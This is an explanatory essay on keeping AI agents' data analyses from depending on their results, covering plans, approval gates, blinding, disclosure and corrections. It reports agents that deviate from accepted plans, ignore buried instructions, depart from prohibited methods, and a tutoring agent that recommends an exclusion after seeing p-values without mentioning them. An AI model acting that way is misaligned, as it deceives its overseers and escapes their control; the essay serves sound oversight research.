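An agent can accept a plan and then not follow it. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) reports 27 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on records of 7,802 patients with an eye disease. In nine of the runs, the investigators gave the agent a plan that excluded the number of injections from the main survival model and explained why. The agent included the variable anyway in several runs. Four of the eight runs that finished gave a hazard ratio (a measure of relative risk over time) of about 1.22 to 1.26 for one outcome, compared with 1.43 in the original study, though this variable did not cause all of the error.

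In nine other runs, the agent wrote its own plan. One of the two best plans excluded the number of injections, but the agent's code included it anyway. The least specific plan led to the most accurate patient groups. The sample is small, but it shows that a good plan is not evidence of a faithful analysis.

The team should therefore commit to the script as well as the text. On day one, the agent can write the complete tutoring analysis and run it on made-up scores, and someone can check that the script keeps all 400 pupils. When the agent gets the real scores, it runs the same file. Any later edit appears as a difference between two versions.

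### Three gates in HLER

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report the largest test of decisions built into an AI research workflow in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. Their system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), uses language models for reasoning and fixed code for preparing data and estimating effects. It has three approval gates, one each for the research question, the strategy for identifying a causal effect, and publication. Zhu and colleagues compare the gates to preregistration because the principal investigator chooses the question before seeing any estimates and approves the strategy before seeing the final estimates.

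The study had 280 complete runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main experiment of 200 runs, half used HLER and half used a version in which the model wrote its own data and estimation code and moved between stages without gates. The runs were split evenly across four datasets, including a large British health database and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three expert reviewers judged each run. Critical failures occurred in 16 per cent of the HLER runs and 72 per cent of the runs without gates.

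| Share of runs with the problem | HLER | No gates, model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Any critical failure | 16% | 72% |
| Question not feasible with the data | 17% | 63% |
| Causal strategy not credible | 35% | 69% |
| Output inconsistent with the results | 22% | 71% |

In the HLER column, 35 per cent of the runs lacked a credible causal strategy but only 16 per cent counted as failures, apparently because of the scoring. If the investigator refused to publish a flawed run, Zhu and colleagues counted it as successful containment instead of a failure. At least 19 of the 100 HLER runs must therefore have been flawed but contained. The other version had no gate at which anyone could refuse, so its flawed runs could not be counted this way. Judged by causal strategy alone, HLER still halved the failure rate, but that is a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest.

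It is also unclear who operated the gates. Zhu and colleagues describe human gates and a human principal investigator, but they say in their methods section that the version without gates omitted "gate-specific approval agents". These may have been AI agents that made the decisions, or software that passed questions to a person. The researchers did not measure how long anyone spent at a gate or what they looked at.

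The other 80 runs separated the effects of the gates and the fixed code, with 20 runs for each combination. The failure rate was 20 per cent with both, 35 per cent with only the fixed code, 45 per cent with only the gates, and 70 per cent with neither. Removing only the gates added three failures in 20 runs, which could easily be chance, and the same scoring rule favours the versions with gates.

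The study provides only indirect evidence on outcome-dependent sign-off, because it counted critical failures, such as invented references and infeasible questions, and did not measure false positives. It also didn't isolate timing, because no version had the same gates after the estimates. Only the first two gates come before the final estimates, and in one of the two cases that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail, the investigator stopped the research at the third. That run examined whether a Chinese health insurance scheme reduced inflammation by comparing rural residents, the treated group, with urban residents. A check showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began. Early drafts played this down, and the investigator declined to publish. Late gates can therefore catch bad research, but they can't make a choice independent of its result.

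### When agents ask if left to themselves

If a team doesn't schedule when the agent should ask about analysis choices, it has to rely on the agent to decide when to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first came on average 43 per cent of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may behave differently, but an agent that waits until halfway through a data analysis will often have seen a result.

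In their main experiment, Gulati and colleagues withheld a piece of information from the agent and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected number of steps. They used 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs, and measured whether the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The value of an answer depended on what was missing:

| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
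|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (tool-use tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| An input, such as a data source (tool-use tasks) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| A constraint (code repair) | 0.56 | 0.81 | – | 0.68 |

In Gulati and colleagues' figures for constraints, an agent that learned of a rule after 90 per cent of the task still did better than one that never learned it. This contradicts their summary, which concludes that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. An attendance rule is such a constraint, so a late answer about it could still help the tutoring agent finish a sensible analysis, but it would come too late to prevent the damage to the p-value. A team therefore can't use task success to judge when it is too late to ask a statistical question.

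*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the limits on an approver's time. Several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing information, ask the person, or continue work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model adds up penalties for delay, searches, interruptions and the time spent answering. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking earlier, because the person may answer while the agent does that work. The best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions together, so agents can't find it by each rating their own. In 864 simulated cases, a method that considers how the tasks in each pair delay each other had a total penalty 18 to 31 per cent lower on average than three common rules for when to ask.

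The model also shows when to stop searching. Suppose there is an even chance that the tutoring team's earlier papers contain an attendance rule, and that each search would find an existing rule half the time. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. After two failures, a third has only a 10 per cent chance, and the agent might as well ask.

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, and their model includes no penalty for bias. In a data analysis, an agent can safely do less while it waits than their model suggests. It can clean the attendance records and write the script, but if it compares the groups, it will know the result before the answer arrives.

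Anthropic's and OpenAI's published guidance on when a model should wait for or question a person does not distinguish questions asked before a result from those asked after it. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time in long autonomous tasks, and encourages the model to keep working productively in the meantime. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the delay of asking.

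Their rules on disclosure are more useful here. Anthropic's constitution rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, and the Model Spec rules out deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. On a plain reading, the tutoring agent broke both rules when it recommended the exclusion without mentioning either p-value. A team that wants the agent to ask its questions before it has results has to say so in the agent's instructions, and preferably enforce it with file permissions.

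### The cost of questions that turn out not to matter

Asking early takes up the approver's attention with choices that often don't affect the conclusion. If tutoring has no effect, dropping a fifth of the pupils leaves the conclusion unchanged about 96 per cent of the time, so an approver who spends five minutes on the attendance question will usually find afterwards that she could have skipped it.

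But the agent can't know which questions she could have skipped until it has seen the results. If it asks only when the answer would rescue the finding, it saves almost all of her time but brings back the extra false positives. Suppose she accepts half of the exclusions. In 1,000 trials of programmes with no effect, asking early means 1,000 questions. Asking only after the full comparison has failed and the restricted one has succeeded means 21 questions, but also about ten more false positives. Asking early therefore avoids one false positive for every 93 or so extra questions, which take her nearly eight hours to answer. For independent analyses, where late questions do more harm, avoiding one takes about 40 extra questions, or a little over three hours. A false finding about a school programme can easily waste more than a day of other people's work.

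The team can also reduce the time that early questions take. At five minutes each, settling all 317 forks in the football data would take more than 26 hours, but settling only the 17 pivotal ones would take less than an hour and a half. At the other forks, the agent commits to its default option and can report the alternatives later as robustness checks. A laboratory that runs many similar trials can settle its attendance rule once and apply it to all of them.

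A plan may still commit the team to an analysis that it later considers inferior. Vaccaro accepts this drawback and allows deviations if researchers disclose and justify them. If the lead researcher learned after the comparison that one school's scores were wrong, she would report the planned analysis, add the corrected one, and explain when she learned of the error. She would not have to defend the planned analysis as the best estimate.

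## Asking about an unforeseen choice while the results are hidden

Some analysis choices come up only after the data arrive. In the tutoring trial, one school might have entered its marks out of 50 instead of 100, a faulty scanner might have read a page of some answer sheets as blank, or 30 pupils might have left before the final test. A team can't write a rule for every problem in advance, and the agent has to look at the data to understand the problems it finds. It can still ask about a problem without being influenced by the results if it doesn't know which way of handling it would favour tutoring.

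Physicists call this blind analysis. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, recommended it to other sciences in a comment in *Nature*. The method alters the data so that researchers don't know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). Christensen quotes a stricter definition from the comment, in which researchers make every analytical decision and debug every program before they see the relevant results. Preventing outcome-dependent sign-off requires the stricter version, because researchers who have only mostly finished an analysis still have choices to make.

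Hiding the results from both the agent and the approver keeps the false-positive rate at 5 per cent, but a third party then has to do the hiding. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a Bayesian Spectacles post on experimental psychology, splits the work between a data manager, who hides the results, and an analyst, who plans the analysis. When the analyst is an AI agent, the data manager can be a person or a short script.

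### What each method hides

MacCoun and Perlmutter point out that blinding has to preserve the features of the data that the analysis needs. Each method preserves different ones.

| Method | What it hides | What the agent can still examine |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the outcome column | Every score | Attendance, background data, and which scores are missing |
| Shuffling the treatment labels | The difference between the groups | Real scores and how they relate to everything except tutoring |
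| Adding a secret offset | The size and sign of the effect | Standard errors, and how far the estimate moves between analyses |
| Working on simulated data | All real results | The code, and how each option performs when the true effect is known |
| Opening a small fraction | Most of the result | Real scores with real labels for a few pupils |

Withholding the scores is the simplest method, and it is enough for a question about pupils who left, because the data manager can add a column that records whether each pupil has a score. But the agent would not discover that one school marked out of 50. If it had the scores with shuffled labels, it would find this at once, because no score from that school would exceed 50.

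With a secret offset, a script might draw a number between −20 and 20 and add it to every tutored pupil's score. The agent then sees an effect of, say, 14.2 points and can't tell whether tutoring helped. This works well when researchers might stop checking as soon as their result matches a published value, but badly for the attendance fork, because both options contain the same offset. If the estimate rises from 14.2 to 15.6 when the agent drops the absentees, the agent knows that excluding them makes tutoring look better. The data manager could use a different offset for each option, but the agent would then learn nothing by comparing the two estimates. The agent may also be able to work out roughly what the script added, for example if the test has a maximum of 100 and some tutored pupils appear to have scored 112.

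Simulated data contain only the faults someone put there, so they can't reveal an unexpected one. They are useful once the agent has found the fault. For the scanner problem, the agent could simulate scores in which tutoring adds 3 points, blank out a page for a fifth of the pupils, and see which correction comes closest to recovering that effect.

### The attendance fork with shuffled labels

Suppose nobody thought about attendance on day one. After the final test, a script that the agent can't read shuffles the labels "tutored" and "not tutored" among the 400 pupils, then gives the agent a file with the real scores, real attendance and shuffled labels. The agent plots scores against attendance and finds that the 80 pupils who attended less than 80 per cent of the time scored about 10 points lower than the rest.

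The agent can run both analyses on this file. It might get p = 0.64 with everyone and p = 0.47 without the absentees, but neither number contains information about tutoring. The agent then describes the 80 pupils to the lead researcher and asks her which analysis to use. The team records her answer as a commitment. The script then runs the chosen analysis once with the real labels, which gives p = 0.21 or p = 0.03 depending on her choice.

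The p-value is valid even though the agent studied the real scores. The real labels are one of many random arrangements the 400 pupils could have received. If tutoring affects neither scores nor attendance, the agent would have seen the same scores and attendance under any of these arrangements, so its question can't depend on which one was real.

This argument fails if the agent can find the real labels elsewhere, for example in a file from day one. Suppose the labels show that 48 of the 80 absentees were in the tutored group of 200 and 32 were in the other group. Absentees score 10 points lower, so they reduce the tutored group's average by 2.4 points and the other group's by 1.6. The agent can then predict, without comparing the groups' scores, that dropping the absentees will move the estimate about 0.8 points in tutoring's favour.

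Shuffling the labels also hides from the agent any link between tutoring and attendance, which the approver may need to know about. If the late tutoring sessions made pupils miss school, attendance is partly a result of the programme. A second agent could compare attendance between the real groups in a file without scores. It would report only whether the difference exceeds a limit the team has set, not which group attended more.

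### Blind review in clinical trials

Drug trials have a formal stage for questions of this kind, called blind review. It is described in ICH E9, an international guideline on clinical trial statistics that the FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes as guidance. Staff examine the trial data before anyone reveals which patients received which treatment. They may update the statistical analysis plan as a result, but must finish it before they break the blind. They formally record when they finished the plan and when they broke the blind, and an auditor of an AI agent would want the same two times.

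E9 says that because some problems are unpredictable, researchers may sometimes do better to leave the details of handling irregularities until the blind review, provided the protocol says so. They can also use the review to refine their methods for missing values and outliers. If a change affects the main features of the protocol, they have to record it in a formal amendment. Only results from analyses envisaged in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

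The guideline is stricter about exclusions. It allows researchers to drop ineligible patients without any possibility of bias only under four conditions:

- They measured the entry criterion before randomisation.
- They can detect violations completely objectively.
- They scrutinise all patients equally.
- They exclude every violation they detect.

The attendance exclusion fails the first condition, because schools record attendance after the team has assigned pupils to groups. E9 warns that restricting an analysis to compliant patients can severely bias it, since compliance may be related to both the treatment and the outcome. For trials that aim to show a treatment is superior, it normally bases the main analysis on the fullest possible set of patients. A blinded approver could therefore still make a bad choice by dropping the absentees, even though the p-value couldn't have influenced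 her.

### The physics agents and their gate

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that analyses particle collisions and has a built-in blinding procedure. The system, Just Furnish Context (JFC), ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Given a short instruction, such as to measure how often the Higgs boson decays into a pair of tau particles, the agents planned and carried out a complete analysis and reviewed each other's work. After giving the instruction, people took no part until a single gate before the full results.

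At the start, the agents define the signal region, the part of the data where the process they are looking for should show up. From then on they work under a standing order: "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved." The analysis then goes through four stages:

1. **Simulated data.** The agents develop the statistical model on an Asimov dataset, an artificial dataset that matches the theoretical expectation exactly. They also add signals of known size and check that the model recovers them. In their plots, they remove the real data points from the signal region or replace them with artificial ones.
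2. **Ten per cent of the data.** An agent runs the whole analysis on a random tenth of the signal region and looks for problems, such as a model that can't be fitted or a large mismatch with the simulation. Another agent drafts the report.
3. **The human gate.** The system stops and sends a person a request for approval.
4. **All the data.** After approval, an agent runs the analysis on everything and checks the result against the two earlier stages.

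Human physicists work in a similar order. *Search for a Heavy-Philic W' Boson Using Proton-Proton Collisions* (Gombas, 2025) describes a blinding procedure, then presents the results on Asimov data, and then those on real data.

Before the gate, the agents fill in a checklist of seven points:

- The model of the background (collisions that only resemble the signal) passes its tests in every validation region.
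- The agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable.
- The expected results make physical sense.
- The fit recovers artificial signals.
- The 10 per cent sample shows no unexpected problems.
- The reviewing agents have no unresolved objections.
- The draft report is ready to publish except for the full results.

The person receives the checklist, a summary of the draft, the outcome of the agents' reviews, the main results from the 10 per cent sample and the location of all the files. They can approve the analysis, request changes or halt it. If they request changes, the agents revise the analysis, run it again on 10 per cent of the data and return to the gate.

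This gate suits a busy approver because an analysis takes roughly ten hours and, in the simplest case, the approver answers only one question, whether the whole method is ready. The agent can't use the full result to choose what to ask, because that result doesn't exist until the analysis passes the gate. Moreno and colleagues didn't run a version without blinding, so their study shows that agents can work within such a procedure but not how much bias it prevents.

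### What the 10 per cent sample gives away

The person at the gate sees the observed result from a tenth of the data next to the expected one. Moreno and colleagues say that this shows too little to reveal the full result. Whether they are right depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Statistical error shrinks as the sample grows, so a small sample gives a much rougher estimate than the full data. Systematic error, for example from a badly calibrated detector, can shift both estimates by the same amount.

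If both estimates have the same systematic error, they differ only by statistical error, and the typical gap between them is √(1/0.1 − 1) = 3 times the statistical error of the full analysis. The table applies this factor to the uncertainties that Moreno and colleagues report for three measurements. The Z boson is another particle, and GeV is a unit of mass and energy.

| Measurement | Statistical error | Total uncertainty | Typical gap between 10% and full results |
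|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs signal strength | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Z boson mass (GeV) | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| Z boson width (GeV) | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

The 10 per cent result is a poor guide to the final width. The 10 per cent and final results for the mass differ by less than a quarter of the total uncertainty, so a person who has seen the first practically knows the second. The Higgs measurement lies between these two cases.

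In the tutoring trial, opening a tenth of the data means showing the approver the real comparison for 40 pupils. Suppose tutoring has no effect, the exclusion would drop a fifth of the sample, and the approver always picks the option that looks better for tutoring among those 40. The chance of a significant benefit in the final result then rises from 2.5 to about 2.8 per cent. If she had seen the results for all 400 pupils, it would have risen to about 3.5 per cent. The team can remove the smaller increase by leaving the 40 pupils out of the final test, which increases the standard error by about 5 per cent. Leaving out the opened data would not help much when measuring the Z boson mass, because the other 90 per cent of the data contain the same systematic error.

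The option to request changes adds to the leak. JFC draws its 10 per cent sample with a fixed random seed, so the revised analysis presumably uses the same collisions. A person could compare the two versions and approve the one with the more attractive result. A team could avoid this by showing the person whether the model fits the opened data, but not the estimated effect.

### Keeping the outcomes out of reach

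JFC's ban on signal-region data is an instruction, and Moreno and colleagues report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. For example, an agent may keep using fixed font sizes in its plots after being told not to. A wrong font size is easy to see and correct, but once a p-value is in an agent's working context, the only way to remove it is to start a new session.

File permissions are stronger. The data manager's account owns the outcome file, and the agent runs under an account that can't open it. The restriction also has to cover backups, earlier exports, temporary copies and the random seed of the shuffling script, since an agent that knows the seed can reverse the shuffle. Clinical trials have a similar weak point, and ACRO's *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025) advises sponsors whose statistics department generates the randomisation code to consider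 how that process could unblind people. It also quotes the international rule that the parties to a trial must define and document who may see unblinded information. For a team of AI agents, that document would list every agent and account with access to the labels.

A separate process can hold the outcomes and run the analysis, so the agent never handles them. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to test how well agents analyse physics data. The agent develops its analysis on a public dataset and hands over the code, which the evaluators freeze and run offline on simulated datasets that the agent never receives. In the tutoring trial, the agent would write its script using the shuffled file, and the separate process would run it on the real labels.

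One drawback is that code can fail on data its author has never seen. In Novák and colleagues' tests, some of the delivered analyses, mostly from open-weight models, returned no result on any hidden dataset. When a script fails, the agent needs an error message to repair it, and error messages can reveal results. If a script stopped whenever the tutored group had the lower average, the failure alone would reveal the direction of the effect. The separate process should therefore return only the type of error and the line where it occurred, keep a log of every attempt, and accept no new version after it has released an estimate.

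Messages between agents need the same care. JFC starts each agent with no memory of earlier work and gives it only the files for its task, so a team could let one agent see the labels and keep them from another. But the agents also pass information through written files and a shared log. If the unblinded agent writes "the exclusion makes the effect significant" in that log, it unblinds every agent that reads the entry.

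### Where blinding fails

Other columns can reveal the hidden one. Suppose the data manager withholds the test scores but leaves in the teachers' end-of-term grades, which have a correlation of 0.8 with the scores within each group. If tutoring has no effect, the group comparisons on grades and on scores also have a correlation of about 0.8. By the √*f* rule for overlapping samples, an agent that compares the grades learns about as much as if it had seen the scores of 64 per cent of the pupils. If the group labels are shuffled instead, a column for tutoring sessions attended can reveal the true groups, because it is zero for every pupil who was not tutored. The data manager has to look for such columns before releasing the file.

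The agent may also know the answer already, because it might recognise a published trial and recall the main finding from its training data. Novák and colleagues guard against recall by simulating a dataset in which the Higgs mass is 115 GeV, so an agent that reports the known value of 125 GeV is wrong. A team with real data can't change the true answer, but it can hide the names that might let the agent recognise the trial.

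In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) tested how names affect Claude's judgement. A program replaced gene names with codes such as "Gene_088", and Claude ranked the 20 best drug targets out of 100 genes using only the figures supplied. In another session, Claude did the same task with the real names. Across four cancers, an average of 16 per cent of the top 20 differed between the two lists. KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, ranked first in bowel cancer under its own name and fifth under its code. With the name visible, Claude justified its choice by citing existing drugs, which were not in the data. In a similar test on about 500 large US companies, an average of seven of the top 20 changed.

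Some of these differences may be chance, because a model's rankings can vary even when the prompt stays the same, and Cuccarese ran each cancer comparison only once. The model's explanation for KRAS is clearer evidence that it used outside knowledge. Coded names don't always prevent this. Cuccarese notes that a gene with mutations in 42 per cent of bowel cancers is recognisable as KRAS. A tutoring trial with an unusual number of schools and pupils might be just as recognisable. The experiment also tested a model's general opinions about genes and companies, not its memory of a particular study's results.

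Some faults show up only in the results. A large gap from a trusted value is a good reason to look for a fault, but an agent can see the gap only after unblinding. JFC's estimate of the Z boson's width, for example, was 3.4 standard errors below the published value. The final estimate remained low, and in their report the agents traced the gap to an imperfect correction for how many collisions the selection rules let through at different energies.

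The agents handled the Higgs measurement differently, changing the analysis after they had seen the result. The first unblinded result was a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20, where 1 is the theoretical prediction. The analysis used an arbitrary assumption about one source of background, although the agent had already measured that background from real data. When the agent used the measurement in the fit, the result moved to 1.20 ± 1.13. The new version is better justified, and Moreno and colleagues disclose both numbers, but they don't say whether the low value led the agent to the fault. If the agent would have left the assumption alone after a first result of 1.0, the correction depended on the outcome. The agents could have avoided this late correction by varying the assumption on simulated data before unblinding, to see how strongly the result depended on it.

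Drug trials let a separate group look for problems that only the results reveal. Under E9, an independent committee can examine the comparison between treatments while the investigators remain blind, and the investigators learn only whether to continue, stop or modify the trial. A research team could likewise appoint someone to examine the results while its agent remains blind. But if she contacts the agent only when the comparison is disappointing, the agent can infer the result from being contacted. It is safer for her to check the same list of faults in every trial and report on all of them each time. If she finds a fault that isn't on the list, the team can no longer choose blindly how to handle it.

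## What to do when the agent has already seen the results

Once the agent has compared the groups, nobody can blind it to the results. In the tutoring trial, it has run both comparisons, the plan has no attendance rule, and the team still has to decide what to report. The agent can ask the lead researcher a useful question if it tells her everything it has computed and the team treats her answer as a decision made after the results were known.

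### The attendance question, written twice

A misleading request might read:

> Eighty pupils attended less than 80 per cent of the time, so they were hardly exposed to the programme. Including them may hide its effect. I recommend excluding them from the main analysis. Do you approve?

A full disclosure would read:

> The plan has no rule about attendance, so I kept all 400 pupils by default. At 10.14 today I found that tutored pupils scored 1.9 points higher (p = 0.21). I had not raised attendance before seeing that result. At 10.31 I left out the 80 pupils who attended less than 80 per cent of the time, and the difference was 3.5 points (p = 0.03). I have run no other comparison of the scores, and I attach the run log. Keeping all 400 estimates the effect on pupils whatever their attendance. Leaving out the 80 comes closer to the effect on pupils who attend at least 80 per cent of the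 time. Of the 80, 48 were tutored and 32 were not, so tutoring may have affected attendance. Whatever you answer, the paper will give both results in this order, with all 400 pupils as the main analysis. Which comparison should be the main analysis in next term's trial? Does anything in the attendance records make either comparison wrong?

The disclosure adds six things:

| Added to the question | What it tells the lead researcher |
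|---|---|
| Every option the agent ran | Whether 0.03 is the better of two results or the best of twenty |
| The order | That the exclusion followed a disappointing comparison |
| The results | How much the choice matters and which option favours the hypothesis |
| The default | What the team would have reported if the agent had asked nobody |
| Why the question arises now | That the agent didn't raise attendance until it had a result |
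| What the paper will report under either answer | That her approval can't make 0.03 the main result |

The agent also removes its recommendation and the phrase "hardly exposed", which argues for one option, and it states what each option measures. It adds the number of absentees in each group. This counts against the exclusion, because a gap as large as 48 to 32 between groups of 200 would arise by chance only about 5 per cent of the time.

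The agent explains why the question arises now by giving times and the order of events, because the researcher can check these in the run log but can't check a statement about the agent's motives. The developers' rules against misleading by omission already support this kind of message, but a team that wants all six items should put them in a template.

### The disclosure dilemma

Showing the researcher both p-values may sway them towards the analysis that gave 0.03, but hiding the p-values would conceal that the agent asked because of the results.

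Neither approach brings the false-positive rate back to 5 per cent. For an exclusion of this size, the rate is about 7.1 per cent whether she sees both results and always picks a significant one, or sees neither and agrees to every late request.

The dilemma arises only if her answer determines which p-value the team presents as an ordinary test. If the default stays the main analysis whatever she says, its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, and the agent can safely show her everything. She can still decide which analysis answers the more useful question. But her approval can't make the p-value valid for an analysis chosen after the agent saw the results, so the team has to change the report instead.

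This solution needs evidence of what the default was, because an agent that has seen both results could name either comparison as its default. A written plan is the best evidence, followed by the team's practice in earlier trials and the first comparison in the run log. If none of these shows which comparison was the default, neither can count as the planned one.

### Which remedy fits

| Remedy | When it fits | In the tutoring trial |
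|---|---|---|
| Keep the default and report the alternative | The team can show what the default was | The main result is p = 0.21, and 0.03 is a secondary result |
| Report all defensible options | Several options are reasonable and none was clearly the default | The paper shows the result for every attendance rule |
| Correct for the options tried | The team fixed the full list of options before any result | The corrected p-value is 0.04 or 0.06, depending on the method |
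| Confirm on held-out or new data | The finding matters and the agent has not seen the new data | The team tests the attendance rule in the next trial |
| Label the finding exploratory | No valid test is available, or the team is still waiting for one | The paper offers 0.03 as a reason for further study |

A team can combine these remedies. Keeping the default takes the least work, and it suits the tutoring trial because the log shows what the agent ran first. But the choice of remedy can also depend on the results. A team that keeps the default when its result is significant and applies a correction when it isn't gets a second chance at a significant result. The plan should therefore include a rule for questions that come up after the agent has seen the results, such as "the default remains the main analysis".

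### Correcting for the options tried

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of options tried. With two options, 0.03 becomes 0.06. This is too strict when the analyses share most of their data. The team can instead shuffle the labels "tutored" and "not tutored" many times, run both comparisons on each shuffled copy, and count how often the smaller p-value is 0.03 or lower. For two comparisons with a correlation of 0.89, numerical integration puts that frequency at about 4.3 per cent. The result is significant with this method but not with Bonferroni's, so the team would also have to commit to a correction in advance.

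*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that uses shuffling. The paper's system, Brain Researcher, runs brain-imaging analyses under rules that a researcher sets. In one example, it tested a prediction of behaviour from brain connectivity against a null distribution that covered all 38 candidate analyses, not just the chosen one. The prediction had a correlation of 0.19 with actual behaviour and passed the test. This correction accounted for the search across analyses but not for confounding. After adjustment for demographic variables and IQ, the correlation fell to 0.105, below the minimum set for that check, so the claim is limited in the record.

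Any such correction fails if the agent chose the list of options after looking at results. The tutoring agent tried a cutoff of 80 per cent and stopped because it worked. If 80 had failed, the agent might have tried 85 and then 90. The correction must also include the options the agent would have tried on other data, which the log doesn't record.

The error can be large. Suppose an agent is willing to run a default and up to ten independent alternatives, one at a time. After each, it applies Bonferroni's correction for the number run so far, and it stops as soon as a result passes. When there is no effect, it finds a significant result with probability

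1 − (1 − 0.05/1)(1 − 0.05/2) … (1 − 0.05/11) = 0.142.

The false-positive rate is 14.2 per cent, well below the 43.1 per cent without any correction but almost three times the intended rate. Correcting for all 11 from the start would have kept it just under 5 per cent.

If the agent chose its one alternative from a plot of scores against attendance, the log may not even contain the search. In Miao and colleagues' persona experiment, each agent planned every new round from its earlier results, so different data would have produced a different list of 100 analyses. To account for this dependence on the data, a team would have to replay the agent's whole procedure.

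### Reporting every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable combinations of options and reports the full range of results. A specification curve plots the results in order of size, with the choices behind each one shown underneath. If the tutoring trial had four reasonable attendance rules, three ways to treat missing scores and two sets of control variables, the team would report 24 results.

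Instead of reporting a single p-value, the team shows readers how much the answer depends on the analysis choices. Someone who hasn't seen the results should write the list of choices. Otherwise the agent could include 15 attendance cutoffs that all favour tutoring and make the finding look robust.

A summary of the multiverse can also mislead. In one of Chen and colleagues' case studies, Brain Researcher helped to test whether patients with schizophrenia differ from other people more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. Of 24 distinct comparisons, 12 supported the hypothesis. Every comparison that used either of two standard correlation measures supported it, and none that used two other measures of connectivity did. Reporting only that half of the comparisons supported the hypothesis would have hidden this pattern. The tutoring team should therefore report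 results separately for each attendance rule, not only the share of analyses that reached significance.

### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value (short for multiverse value), for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other data. An m-value keeps the data fixed and considers other analyses. If *t*<sub>0</sub> is the reported result and *T*(*A*) is the result of an analysis *A* drawn from a declared set, then

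*m* = 2 × min{P(*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*<sub>0</sub>), P(*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub>)}.

For example, if 10 of 500 analyses give an effect at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 2 × 10/500 = 0.04.

Agentic Bootstrap is a method for estimating the m-value. AI agents generate the analyses, and a separate AI reviewer removes those with major errors. For the question about immigration and welfare, 20 agents argued from each of three positions (for immigration, against it and neutral). They produced about 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 passed the review. The middle 95 per cent of the test statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses of the same dataset included both strongly significant negative effects and significant positive ones. Measured as effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95 per cent confidence interval.

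Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by 42 human teams in this distribution. If the human analyses had been random draws from it, 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1 per cent below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5 and 1.8 per cent. Among statistically significant analyses, 40 per cent of the humans' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7 per cent of the agents'. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

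Other explanations are also possible. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never produced, so some may be unusual because people and agents work differently. An analysis can also be unusual because it is better than the rest, for instance if it alone adjusts for an important confounder.

An ordinary m-value doesn't show that a finding is true, either. If chance put stronger pupils in the tutored group, almost every analysis of the trial will show a benefit, and the m-value will look ordinary. It also doesn't correct the p-value. If most attendance rules gave p-values close to 0.03, readers would learn that the chosen cutoff gave a typical result, but the team would still have chosen it after seeing the scores.

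The m-value is also calibrated only for the declared set of analyses, which depends on the model, the prompts and the personas. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with OpenAI's Codex, the two versions agreed on whether *m* was below 0.05 for 93 per cent of the human analyses. That agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one question. The set also isn't neutral, because two-thirds of the agents had an assigned belief and all of them saw earlier results as they worked. Opposing beliefs probably widen the range of results, which would make a selectively chosen analysis harder to spot.

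### Confirming on data the agent has not seen

If the agent had no access to some of the data, the team can use them to test what it found. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a procedure with four files: written instructions, a scoring program that the agent may not change, one script that it may change, and a log. The agent edits the script, runs the scoring program, keeps the edit if the score improves, and records every attempt. After the search ends, the researcher scores the final script once on held-out data.

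Shin had Claude Code look for better ways to combine professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. It made 661 attempts across three separate searches. The table gives the typical forecast error as a fraction of the error from simply averaging the forecasts, so lower is better.

| Method | Search data, to 2016 | Held-out data, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
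| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |
| Two best methods from the original study | 0.954 and 0.916 | 0.974 for both |

The third search looked better than the first on the search data but did worse than a simple average on the held-out data. The second search halved the error at first but reduced it by only a fifth on new data. The log also shows that all three searches departed from the task by mixing in other techniques. The instructions prohibited combining the specified method with others, though they also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled.

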